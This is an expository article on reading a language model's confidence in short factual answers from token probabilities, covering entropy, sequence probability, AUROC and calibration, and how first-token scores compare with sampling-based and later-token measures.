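# Reading a language model's confidence in a short answer from token probabilities at different answer positions

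## How a short answer becomes a series of probabilities

A large language model writes a reply one token at a time. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Most common English words are single tokens, while rarer names are split into two or more. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, often 50,000 to 200,000. Given a passage, the model computes the probability of each token in this vocabulary coming next. One token is then added to the passage, and the model predicts again.

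A language model assigns a probability to every token it generates, and these probabilities look like a measure of its confidence. Developers would like to use them that way, because a system that could tell its likely errors from its likely successes could withhold an answer, look the fact up or pass the question to a person. Confidence can also be estimated by asking the model to state its chance of being right (verbalized confidence), or by sampling several answers and counting how many agree in meaning with the main one (semantic agreement). Token probabilities take less computation than repeated sampling, because the model computes them anyway.

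Even a one-word answer may take two tokens. When an answer has more than one token, we can read confidence from the probability of each token and from the model's internal state at every position, including the one just after the answer. How much the later readings add to the first depends on how the model produces them.

### From logits to an answer

At each step the model produces one real number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

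pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Softmax converts the logits into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The program then picks a token by some rule. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "all", so the same prompt always yields the same text. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" would come up about a third of the time. Most systems also have a temperature setting, and the program divides every logit by this number before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, even though the model's original logits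 are the same. That is reason enough to hesitate before reading a token probability as the chance that the token is correct.

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads over its options:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely. In the four-word example, it is about 1.75 bits. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) defines first-token confidence using the entropy at the first answer token.

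For an answer of several tokens, the model repeats the procedure with the earlier tokens in place. Jurafsky and Martin take the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a likely first token, and once "Charles" stands in the text, "Darwin" is a likely second. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these steps. For a question q and answer tokens w₁ to wₙ:

P(w₁ … wₙ | q) = P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

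This factorization is exact because it follows from the definition of conditional probability, and it requires no assumptions about how the model works. The product is called the sequence probability. Strictly, it should also include the probability that the model stops after wₙ, but the examples below leave that out. Because every factor is at most one, longer answers tend to have smaller products, so many researchers use the length-normalized likelihood, which is the nth root of the product. One can score any answer this way, including one the model didn't write, by placing it after the question and reading off the probability the model gives each token in turn.

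### Two invented answers

Two made-up cases show what the factorization hides once someone has multiplied it out.

In case A, the question asks for an early president of the United States. The first answer token is "John" with probability 0.8 or "James" with probability 0.2. The next token after "John" is "Adams" or "Tyler", with probability 0.5 each. The next token after "James" is always "Monroe". In case B, the question asks for the capital of South Carolina, and the first token is "Colum" (0.4), "Charles" (0.35) or "Green" (0.25). Each can continue in only one way, giving Columbia, Charleston or Greenville.

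| | Case A: "John Adams" | Case B: "Columbia" |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Second token, given the first | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Sequence probability | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Length-normalized likelihood | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Entropy at the first token | 0.72 bits | 1.56 bits |
| Entropy over whole answers | 1.52 bits | 1.56 bits |

"John Adams" and "Columbia" have the same sequence probability and the same length-normalized likelihood. The two questions also have about the same total uncertainty over whole answers, but it is distributed differently across the tokens. In case A, the first token accounts for 0.72 bits, less than half the total. The surname adds 0.8 bits (0.8 × 1 bit), because "Adams" and "Tyler" are equally likely after "John". In case B, all the uncertainty is at the first token, because the second only completes the word. Someone who read only the first token would therefore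 think "John Adams" twice as probable as "Columbia", and someone who read only the last would think "Columbia" certain.

Case B exaggerates a real pattern. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured higher average certainty on the later pieces of split words than on the first pieces. A change to Case A shows how greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. If five surnames could follow "John", each with probability 0.2, greedy decoding would still start with "John" and end on an answer with probability 0.16, although "James Monroe" has probability 0.2.

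A probability of 0.4 means that the model would write "John Adams" in about forty of a hundred answers sampled at a temperature of one. Whether forty percent of answers with that score are true can only be determined by checking them against the facts.

### Hidden states and probes

Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers, from about a dozen to about a hundred. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, at that token's position. The model converts the final layer's hidden state into logits for the next token, so the distribution over the first answer token comes from the position just before it. Likewise, the hidden state at "John" reflects that token and produces the split between "Adams" and "Tyler". A hidden state may also contain information that doesn't appear in the next-token probabilities. Researchers look for this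 information by training a probe, a small classifier (often a logistic regression) that predicts from a hidden state whether an answer is right. They fit the probe to hidden states from many answers labeled right or wrong, then test it on new answers. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain information related to correctness, but the model may or may not use it.

### Ranking and calibration

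Two numbers dominate the evaluation of confidence scores. They measure different things, and a score can do well on one while failing the other.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, a model gives ten answers. Five score 0.9, and four of those are right. The other five score 0.6, and two of those are right. Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 10/2) / 24, or about 0.71.

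Expected calibration error (ECE) treats the score as a probability and measures how far it is from the actual accuracy. One sorts the answers into bins by score, often ten of equal width, and finds the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. In the example, the answers at 0.9 are right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.1, and the answers at 0.6 are right 40% of the time, a gap of 0.2. The ECE is 0.15.

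If the same ten answers instead scored 0.25 when right and 0.15 when wrong, the ranking would be perfect, with an AUROC of 1. But the ECE would be 0.51, because answers scored 0.25 would always be right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives an example of the opposite failure, in which every answer scores 0.6 and 60% are right. The ECE is then zero, but the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

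| Scores for the same ten answers | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five, 0.6 for five | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 if right, 0.15 if wrong | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 for all | 0.50 | 0.00 |

In real data too, AUROC can change substantially while ECE stays almost the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets and kept the answers and their correctness labels fixed. They changed only the scoring context, which is the text that precedes an answer when its token probabilities are read. The length-normalized likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question, little better than guessing, and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answers. ECE was 0.309 in the first context and 0.308 in the second, because the average score rose from 0.149 to 0.732 and went from mostly too low to too high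 by a similar amount.

AUROC is usually a fairer test of token probabilities than calibration, because the probability that a model writes an answer need not equal the probability that the answer is right. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than a poor AUROC. With some labelled answers, one can stretch or shift the scores until they match the observed accuracy, but no adjustment that keeps the scores in order can change the AUROC.

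Yona and colleagues find that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71 on a set of answers, a quarter of which were wrong. Withholding enough low-scoring answers to reduce the error rate to 5% also meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, about 28% of the correct answers are still discarded.

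### Questions and answers

An AUROC also depends on which answers go into the comparison. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) covers 33 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that spans dozens of subjects. One model's confidence has an AUROC of 0.712 over the whole exam, 0.889 on applied subjects, and 0.485 on natural science, which is no better than chance.

A test that pools answers to different questions creates a more basic mixture. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two questions and ten responses to each. For the first question, nine responses are correct and all ten have a score of 1. For the second, only one response is correct and all ten have a score of 0. Pooling the twenty responses gives 100 pairs of a correct and an incorrect response. The correct one scores higher in 81 pairs, ties in 18 and scores lower in 1, so the AUROC is 0.9. But within either question every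 response has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. The score distinguishes the easy question from the hard one but doesn't help anyone pick the right response to either.

Cross-question discrimination is how well a score separates questions the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues measure it by averaging the scores of all responses to each question, then computing how often the question with the higher accuracy also has the higher average score. Within-question discrimination is how well a score separates right from wrong answers to the same question. They measure it by computing an AUROC for each question that has both kinds of response, then averaging over questions. A system that decides whether to look a fact up needs only the first ability, while one that chooses among several sampled answers needs the second. In case A, the sequence probability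 is 0.4 for both "John Adams" and "John Tyler", so it doesn't help in choosing between them, even if it ranks answers well across other questions.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled figure as a weighted average:

AUROC(pooled) = λ × AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. In the two-question example, λ is 0.18, the within part is 0.5, and the between part is 0.988 (81 wins out of 82 pairs). These values combine to give 0.9 again.

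With one answer per question, no pairs come from the same question, and λ is zero. A test that uses a single greedy answer to each question therefore cannot measure within-question discrimination, however high its AUROC or however many questions it includes. Repeating greedy decoding returns the same answer, so the test needs different answers to the same question, either sampled or supplied.

A probe's AUROC can be much higher on attempts pooled across problems than among attempts at the same problem. Published AUROCs for probes on hidden states in written reasoning range from 0.79 to 0.95, some of them from the first four tokens. Bulut reconstructed one such early probe and got 0.849 on pooled attempts, close to the published result, but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. On 192,000 responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, an estimate of each problem's difficulty that ignored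 the text of the attempt reached 0.873. These readings come from the start of long mathematical reasoning, and Bulut acknowledges that positions nearer an answer, or larger models, may give different results.

Some confidence scores reflect more than question difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares only attempts at questions with identical difficulty scores, across nine benchmarks and four models. Among these attempts, verbalized confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.74. This is weaker evidence than a comparison within one question, because two questions with the same difficulty score may still differ in how hard they are for the model.

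## Confidence at the first answer token

When a model answers a factual question in a few words, the first answer token often determines which person, place or thing the answer names. In case B above, for example, all the uncertainty about the answer is at the first token. If most short answers follow this pattern, a developer can measure confidence from the first token's probability and ignore the later tokens.

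The chain rule for entropy gives what this leaves out:

H(whole answer) = H(first token) + average H(remaining tokens, given the first)

The second term is never negative (it is zero in case B and 0.8 bits in case A), so the entropy at the first token is at most the entropy over whole answers. Gabriel and Wang argue that for short factual answers the first token shows most of the uncertainty, and that sampling many answers takes a lot of compute to estimate the same uncertainty.

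### Two scores from one distribution

The simplest first-token score is the maximum probability, the probability of the most likely token at that position. Under greedy decoding, this is the probability of the token the model writes. This score doesn't reflect how the remaining probability is spread. If the top token has probability 0.5, the other half could all be on one other token or be spread evenly over fifty. The maximum probability is 0.5 in both cases, but the entropy is 1 bit in the first and 3.8 bits in the second.

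Gabriel and Wang use the entropy. They take the 100 most probable tokens at the first answer position and divide each probability by the sum of all 100, so that the new values p̃ᵢ add up to one. Their score is

φ = 1 − H / log 100, where H = −Σ p̃ᵢ log p̃ᵢ

The entropy over 100 tokens is at most log 100, so φ is 1 when a single token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. In the example with a top probability of 0.5, φ is 0.85 with one rival and 0.42 with fifty. It is 0.89 for "John Adams" and 0.77 for "Columbia".

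The model gives "Colum" a probability of only 0.4, so a score of 0.77 doesn't mean a 77% chance of being right. If ten tokens were equally likely, the score would still be 0.5. This doesn't matter for AUROC, but anyone who wants a probability has to calibrate the score first.

The cut-off at 100 tokens is probably harmless. In *How Confident Is the First Token?*, Chen, Ju and Qi (2026) computed the same kind of entropy for text-classification tasks, and the result barely changed whether they kept 50, 100 or 500 tokens or the full vocabulary. There is less evidence on whether entropy beats the maximum probability, which Gabriel and Wang didn't test. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six Llama models, and entropy had the higher AUROC on all of them, by 0.017 to 0.042. But they averaged each measure over the least certain tokens anywhere in a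 response, so the result may not hold for the first token alone.

Because φ describes the whole distribution, it doesn't depend on which token the model picks. If the model samples "Colum" once and "Green" another time, both answers score 0.77. φ therefore has no within-question discrimination unless the answers begin with different wrappers. The probability of the chosen token differs between the two answers (0.4 and 0.25), so it could separate them.

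### Where the answer starts

Computing either score requires finding the first answer token. Gabriel and Wang scan the greedy answer from the beginning, skip whitespace, punctuation and literal prefixes such as "Answer", and read the distribution at the next token. If nothing remains, they use the first token the model wrote.

They make this easier by prompting the model to answer in as few words as possible, without explanations. But the rule, as they describe it, doesn't skip articles. For "The Beatles" it would stop at "The", where the probabilities mostly reflect whether the answer begins with an article. A reply that opened with "It is" would cause the same problem. Gabriel and Wang don't report how many such cases there were.

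### The test against sampling

Gabriel and Wang tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5) on 1,000 questions from PopQA, which covers entities from famous to obscure, and 1,000 from the quiz collection TriviaQA. They used a larger Qwen model to mark each greedy answer right or wrong against a list of accepted answers.

To measure semantic agreement, they sampled ten more answers to each question. A separate model, trained to decide whether one statement follows from another, grouped answers that implied each other. The score is the share of the ten samples in the same group as the greedy answer. To measure verbalized confidence, they showed each model its own answer and asked it to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100.

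| Dataset and model | Accuracy | First-token AUROC | Semantic agreement AUROC | Verbalized AUROC | p-value, first token against semantic agreement | AUROC gain from adding semantic agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama | 27% | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.632 | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| PopQA, Mistral | 25% | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.701 | <0.001 | 0.009 |
| PopQA, Qwen | 19% | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.782 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
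| TriviaQA, Llama | 64% | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.614 | 0.105 | 0.019 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 62% | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.696 | 0.416 | 0.045 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 52% | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.774 | 0.014 | 0.024 |

The mean AUROC is 0.820 for the first token, 0.793 for semantic agreement and 0.700 for verbalized confidence. The p-values come from redrawing the 1,000 questions at random, with repeats, and recomputing both AUROCs each time. Only three of the six differences from semantic agreement are significant at the 0.05 level, and the one on TriviaQA would no longer be significant after a standard correction for six comparisons. Gabriel and Wang therefore claim only that the first token matches semantic agreement. This is still useful because the first token requires one generated answer instead of eleven.

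Gabriel and Wang also tested whether first-token confidence and semantic agreement contain the same information. The correlation between the two scores ranges from 0.54 to 0.76, and a logistic regression that uses both has an average AUROC 0.021 higher than the first token alone. They conclude that the first token captures most of what semantic agreement measures. That is a fair reading, but the 0.021 gain is nearly as large as the first token's average lead over semantic agreement (0.027), so the gain is worth reporting if the lead is.

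The semantic agreement baseline in this comparison may also be weaker than it needs to be. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) shows that models trained on entailment often treat answers with the same meaning as different. On a scale where identical meaning should score near 1, pairs such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." averaged 0.29. Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement to recognize when two answers to a question state the same fact. On TriviaQA, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy, a method closely related to semantic agreement, from 0.577 to 0.840.

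Gabriel and Wang's semantic agreement averaged 0.748 on TriviaQA, far above the other study's 0.577, probably because their prompt asked for very short answers, which left little room for rewording. The two studies also used different models and sampling settings. Still, nobody has compared the first token with semantic agreement under the better grouping, and the first token might do worse.

### What the experiment leaves open about later tokens

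Gabriel and Wang's results show that one exact reading at the first token can do as well as ten samples. They didn't test sequence probability or any other score that uses the probabilities of later tokens, so their results don't show that the second and third tokens are useless. *TRACE* (2026) points out that an answer may go wrong only at a final digit or an entity name.

The paper's own baselines suggest that words after the first matter, at least for scores based on sampling. Besides semantic agreement, the paper reports three cruder scores, each the share of samples that matched the greedy answer in wording. The mean AUROC was 0.752 for matching on the first word alone, 0.782 for the first three words, and 0.791 for the full answer.

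The first-token score was significantly better than first-word agreement in all six comparisons, even though both are based on the start of the answer. One likely reason is that agreement among ten samples is less precise. It can take only eleven values, so many answers tie, and if the true share is 0.6, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.15. Gabriel and Wang also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, which pushes the samples toward the most probable answers. Some of the first token's advantage may therefore come from using exact probabilities rather than from its position. Finding out what the later tokens add would require reading their exact probabilities too.

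φ may also merely track answer length, since wrong answers tend to be longer. The correlation between φ and the number of answer tokens lies between −0.11 and −0.25. When Gabriel and Wang controlled for correctness, the correlation almost disappeared on PopQA (−0.02 to −0.04). On TriviaQA it was still −0.18 for Llama and −0.17 for Mistral, so longer answers there get somewhat lower scores among equally correct answers. The first token's lead over semantic agreement is also smaller on TriviaQA, averaging 0.016 compared with 0.036 on PopQA.

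All these results come from small models and English questions, and the judge was from the same family as one of the models it judged. Each question had one greedy answer, so every AUROC in the table measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones across different questions.

### When the first token isn't the answer

Many benchmarks score multiple-choice questions from the first token of the reply, taking whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" has the highest probability at that position as the model's choice. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) compared this choice with the text that six chat models went on to write. On MMLU, the two disagreed on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B, 13.2% for Llama 2 70B and 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B, even though the prompt asked for a single letter. On survey questions about public issues, the mismatch for Llama 2 7B reached 66.2%.

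The models often began with a word such as "Sure", or declined to answer. Suppose "Sure" has probability 0.97 at the first position and the four letters share the remaining 0.03. The model would then almost never write even the most probable letter there, but rescaling the four probabilities to add up to one hides this. Llama 2 7B refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, yet one of the letters always had the highest probability of the four.

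The letter probabilities can also reflect the prompt's format rather than the question. When Wang and colleagues included a format example that ended in "Answer: C", the first-token reading of Llama 2 70B gave C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% with a plain instruction to start with a letter.

Reading a later token fixes part of the problem. In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) noticed that Llama 2 always opened with a space token and Gemma 7B usually opened with "Answer:", so they read Llama's second token and Gemma's third. This made the choices slightly more stable under changes to the question, but the written answers were still more stable. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU was 30.2% when scored by the first token and 50.8% when scored by its written answer.

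Skipping wrappers can't help when the first token only looks like an answer, as in a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and proposes writing the opening of the reply for the model, with a phrase such as "The correct option is:", then reading the next token. Across fourteen benchmarks, this raised the average first-token accuracy of each of the eight models tested by between 1.8 and 25.9 points. Gemma 2 9B gained the most, and its accuracy on MMLU rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. Calibration also improved, although a fixed opening changes the scoring context, which can shift confidence by itself.

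The mismatch that Wang and colleagues found in 2024 largely depends on which token position is read and what the model has been led to write there. Gabriel and Wang avoid most of it because they read the distribution at a token the model actually wrote, after a prompt that discourages preambles. The mismatch can reappear when a developer applies the same score to a chat system that answers in full sentences.

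### Several right answers share one probability

Even at the right position, the first token can have a low probability because the question has many good answers. When Ma and colleagues asked Llama 2 to name an American president, the most probable first name was "Barack", with a probability of 0.377, since "George", "Abraham" and others were also acceptable. The same model gave its first token a very high probability when asked about the future of the universe, which physicists haven't settled, so by this measure that answer looks more reliable than the one about presidents.

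Training produces this pattern. When a training text continues with "Barack", the update raises the probability of "Barack" and lowers that of every other token, including "George". When another text continues with "George", the reverse happens. Training on one correct answer therefore lowers the probability of other correct answers in the same way as it lowers that of wrong ones.

Softmax also discards the overall size of the logits. Ma and colleagues point out that logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities as 30 and 28 (0.88 and 0.12). They propose treating large logits as a sign that the model was trained on much relevant text. Several high logits would then mean that it has learned several answers, and several low ones that it lacks the relevant knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, their score had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80, against 0.64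 to 0.73 for entropy. The theory behind the score is less convincing, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged. The loss alone therefore does not train the model to keep the overall level meaningful, and any information in that level must come from some other feature of training.

Counting the right answers would correct for the split only if the probability divided evenly among them. A probability of 0.25 would then be as good as certainty for a question with four right answers. There is evidence that the probability doesn't divide evenly. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three commercial "decision models", which return a probability for each option on a list and write no text. He gave them lists of five identical copies of a correct option, so each copy should get 0.2. The average gap between the most and least probable copies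 ranged from 17 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Two of the three models, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, chose the copy listed first in 76% to 98% of their answers. These systems may not compute their probabilities from a first token, so the result applies to first-token confidence only by analogy.

Synonyms split the first-token probability even when there is only one right answer. Suppose the question in case B asked for a country, and the first-token probabilities were 0.4 for "United", 0.35 for "Britain" and 0.25 for "UK". The score would again be 0.77, though every answer names the same place. "Twelve" and "12" split the probability in the same way. If answers were sampled and grouped with a good test of meaning, the synonyms would fall into one group and agreement would be complete. This is the clearest case where semantic agreement has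 information that a first-token score lacks. It is also consistent with the small improvement from adding semantic agreement in all six of Gabriel and Wang's comparisons.

### Confident falsehoods

A model that has learned a common error will give the wrong first token a high probability, and nothing in the distribution distinguishes this from knowledge. Gabriel and Wang say they don't expect their score to catch such cases. Its average AUROC of 0.764 on TriviaQA means that the wrong answer scores higher in nearly a quarter of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer, counting ties as half.

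Drawing more samples doesn't help here, because if a wrong first token has probability 0.95, nearly all of the ten samples will start with it and semantic agreement will be high. Catching the error requires information from outside the model's distribution, such as a search result.

Confidence can also come from how common a word is. Chen and colleagues warn that models tend to give frequent labels a very high probability whether or not the text supports them. They adjust for this by multiplying the first-token entropy by (1 − q)², where q is the share of examples that have the predicted label. But this lowers the entropy most for frequent labels, so a confident mistake on a frequent label looks even less uncertain. The adjustment may reduce false alarms, but it can't detect the overconfidence they describe.

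### Why letters are the cleanest case

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these difficulties if the model replies with a letter immediately. The letter is a single token with no synonyms, and in a well-made test only one option is right. Because the answer is one token long, the maximum probability, the sequence probability and the length-normalized likelihood are all equal. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) uses this setting for DeepSeek-v3.2, with up to ten options per question, and computes both the maximum probability and the entropy over the letters alone.

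Classification labels come close to this when each begins with a different token. Chen and colleagues used their adjusted entropy to measure uncertainty on ACE, a difficult set of event-classification examples. Dropping the most uncertain 20% of predictions raised accuracy from about 51% to 60.9%.

A multiple-choice question only requires a model to recognize the answer, not to produce it. A good AUROC on answer letters is therefore weak evidence that first-token confidence works on open questions, and it is no evidence of what later tokens would add.

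Option letters also introduce their own bias. In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues shuffled the options and measured how much the chosen answer varied. For Llama 2 7B, the first-token choices had an entropy of 1.04 bits across the shuffles, where 2 bits would mean that the model chose all four options equally often. Its written answers varied less, with an entropy of 0.68 bits.

A model choosing from a list can't indicate that none of the options is right unless the list includes that as an option. When Munot gave the decision models lists with no correct option, two of the three, d1 and TypeSafe AI's Jev, still answered every time, with average confidence between 0.49 and 0.87.

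## What the probabilities of later tokens measure

An answer letter takes one token, but names, dates and titles usually take several. The model computes each later token's probability given the earlier answer tokens, just as if they were part of the question. A later token's probability therefore reflects how well it fits the answer so far, and it can be high even when the answer began wrongly.

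In case B, suppose the model is asked for the capital of South Carolina and samples "Charles", which has a probability of 0.35. The next token, "ton", has a probability of 1, even though Charleston is the wrong answer. That probability is a conditional confidence, because it measures only how likely "ton" is given that "Charles" came before it. A user needs an unconditional confidence, which is the chance that a token is right when the tokens before it may be wrong.

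In *Unconditional Truthfulness*, Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 7B which language has the most speakers worldwide without being an official language of the United States. The model began with "Spanish", which led to a wrong answer. Every token except that first one had a high probability, so scores that combined the raw probabilities of all the tokens made the answer look reliable.

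The probabilities of later tokens can still indirectly reveal a wrong first token. If a model begins a scientist's name with the wrong first name, no familiar surname may fit, and the probability at the second token may be spread over dozens of options. But if the model wrongly begins a city's name with "Charles", the token "ton" completes a familiar name, Charleston, so its probability can be high despite the mistake. A probe on the model's hidden state at "ton" might still detect the mistake.

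### How uncertainty divides among the tokens

The chain rule for entropy, given above for the first token and the rest, extends to every token in an answer:

H(w₁ … wₙ | q) = H(w₁ | q) + H(w₂ | q, w₁) + … + H(wₙ | q, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each term after the first is an average over all the ways the answer could have begun, weighted by their probabilities. In case A, the two terms are 0.72 and 0.80 bits, and in case B they are 1.56 and 0 bits.

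To get the total entropy, add up the token entropies in each of many sampled answers and average the sums. A single answer isn't enough. In case A, the second token has an entropy of 1 bit after "John" and 0 after "James", so the entropies add up to 1.72 bits for "John Adams" and 0.72 for "James Monroe". Four-fifths of sampled answers begin with "John", so the average is 1.52 bits.

The same decomposition works for a single answer if we replace entropy with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability. "John Adams" has a surprisal of 0.32 bits at the first token and 1 bit at the second. "Columbia" has 1.32 bits at the first token and 0 bits at the second, so both answers total 1.32 bits.

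The second term can be large even when the model is sure of the facts. After "United States", a model might stop or continue with "of America", and the entropy at that point would measure only uncertainty about wording. It counts in the chain rule the same way as uncertainty between "Adams" and "Tyler".

### When later tokens decide the answer

The first token can't distinguish between two plausible answers that share it. Two people may have the same first name, and titles often begin with the same word. A model choosing among Shakespeare's history plays may assign "Henry" a probability near 1, then spread probability almost evenly over the tokens that specify which Henry.

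Years and other numbers are a more extreme case. Suppose a model is asked when Napoleon died and generates "1821" one digit at a time, with probabilities of 1.00, 0.99, 0.70 and 0.60. The first digit is certain because every plausible year begins with 1. The sequence probability is only 0.42, mostly because of uncertainty about the last two digits.

Some models instead group up to three digits in a token. With the same probabilities for each year, "182" would have a probability of 0.69 and the final "1" a probability of 0.60. The sequence probability is still 0.42, but the first token's probability is now 0.69 instead of 1.00. A score read at the first token therefore depends partly on how the model's vocabulary divides the answer.

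Later tokens also matter for choosing among several sampled answers to one question. "John Adams" and "John Tyler" have the same first-token score. If the model then gave "Adams" a probability of 0.7 and "Tyler" 0.3, only their second-token scores would differ.

### How much the first token misses within a word

Psychologists who study reading have the same measurement problem. To estimate how uncertain a reader is about the next word, they usually compute a language model's entropy over only the word's first token, for convenience. *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (Clark, Oh and Schuler, 2025) compares this shortcut with an estimate of entropy over whole words.

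They couldn't sum over all words, because a model can build an unlimited number of them from its tokens. Instead they used GPT-2 small to sample 512 possible next words at each point in a text, letting each word run until the next space. For each sample they added up the surprisals of its tokens, and then they averaged over the samples:

H(word) ≈ −(1/512) Σ log₂ P(sampled word)

This estimate is right on average, and more samples make it more precise.

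On a collection of English stories, word entropy was higher than first-token entropy for all ten of the most frequent parts of speech, as the chain rule predicts. Clark and colleagues found a larger relative gap for nouns and adjectives than for prepositions, probably because more of the possible nouns and adjectives take several tokens. This unevenness can affect AUROC, which a uniform gap would leave unchanged. Short factual answers consist mostly of nouns and names, so one would expect the shortcut of using first-token entropy to do worst on them.

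The difference was large enough to affect predictions of human reading times. On the story collection, which 181 people read at their own pace, adding first-token entropy to a model of reading times raised its log likelihood on held-out data by 29, while adding word entropy raised it by 72. With a variant of entropy that gives more weight to unlikely words, the gains were 60 for the first token and 272 for the word. In the eye-tracking data the gains were small, and ordinary first-token entropy did slightly better than word entropy in five of six comparisons.

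None of this tests whether entropy predicts correct answers. GPT-2 small is also an old model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Clark and colleagues note that a larger vocabulary may reduce the distortion, because more words would be single tokens. But it would help much less with full names, since "John Adams" would normally still take at least two tokens.

### Word pieces that only finish a word

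Zhou and colleagues compared word pieces using 660,480 responses from five recent reasoning models. One of their measures is the log probability of the most likely token at each position. The averages below are converted back to probabilities.

| Word length | First piece | Second piece | Third piece | Fourth piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pieces | 0.80 | 0.98 | | |
| Three pieces | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.99 | |
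| Four pieces | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Almost all the uncertainty is at the first piece, as in case B. This held for every combination of model, dataset and word length, on all four certainty measures. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the first piece helps select the word and the later ones complete its spelling or grammatical form.

If the later pieces of split words and numbers are nearly certain in right and wrong answers alike, they dilute an average over all tokens. Zhou and colleagues dropped these pieces, left the other tokens in place and recomputed the average for each response. Within-question AUROC rose in only six to eight of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset, depending on the certainty measure, and the average gain was between 0.001 and 0.003. It rose on two sets of competition mathematics problems and fell on a set of graduate-level science questions. Cross-question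 discrimination improved by 0.003 to 0.006 on average, but for one model it fell by 0.03 on one measure.

This is weak evidence about short answers. The responses were long reasoning texts, in which the later pieces of split words made up less than 4% of the tokens, so dropping them could barely change the average. In a two-token answer, the later piece is half of the tokens. The test also dropped the later parts of split numbers. These often carry content, unlike the "ton" in "Charleston", and dropping the last digits of "1821" removes most of what the model was unsure about.

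The kind of token also affects the probability, independently of position. In the same responses, the most likely token had an average probability of 0.77 where the model wrote ordinary words, 0.89 where it wrote punctuation or formatting, and 0.98 where it wrote digits. Two equally uncertain answers can therefore have different average probabilities because one includes quotation marks or a full stop.

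### Errors are easiest to detect where they begin

If later tokens mostly follow from earlier ones, the model's uncertainty about an error should appear at the error's first token and then fade. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, tested this on RAGTruth, a corpus of model responses to question-answering, summarization and data-to-text tasks. Annotators marked the passages that conflict with the source material or add baseless information. The corpus contains no logits, so Snel and Oh reproduced them for the four open models they could run, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2.

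A hallucinated span is an unbroken run of marked tokens. Each model had between 1,395 and 1,953 spans, with a median length of six to eight tokens. The paper sorts the marked tokens by position within the span and by whether the span was the first, second or a later one in its response. The second sorting checks whether the pattern also holds for errors that follow other errors.

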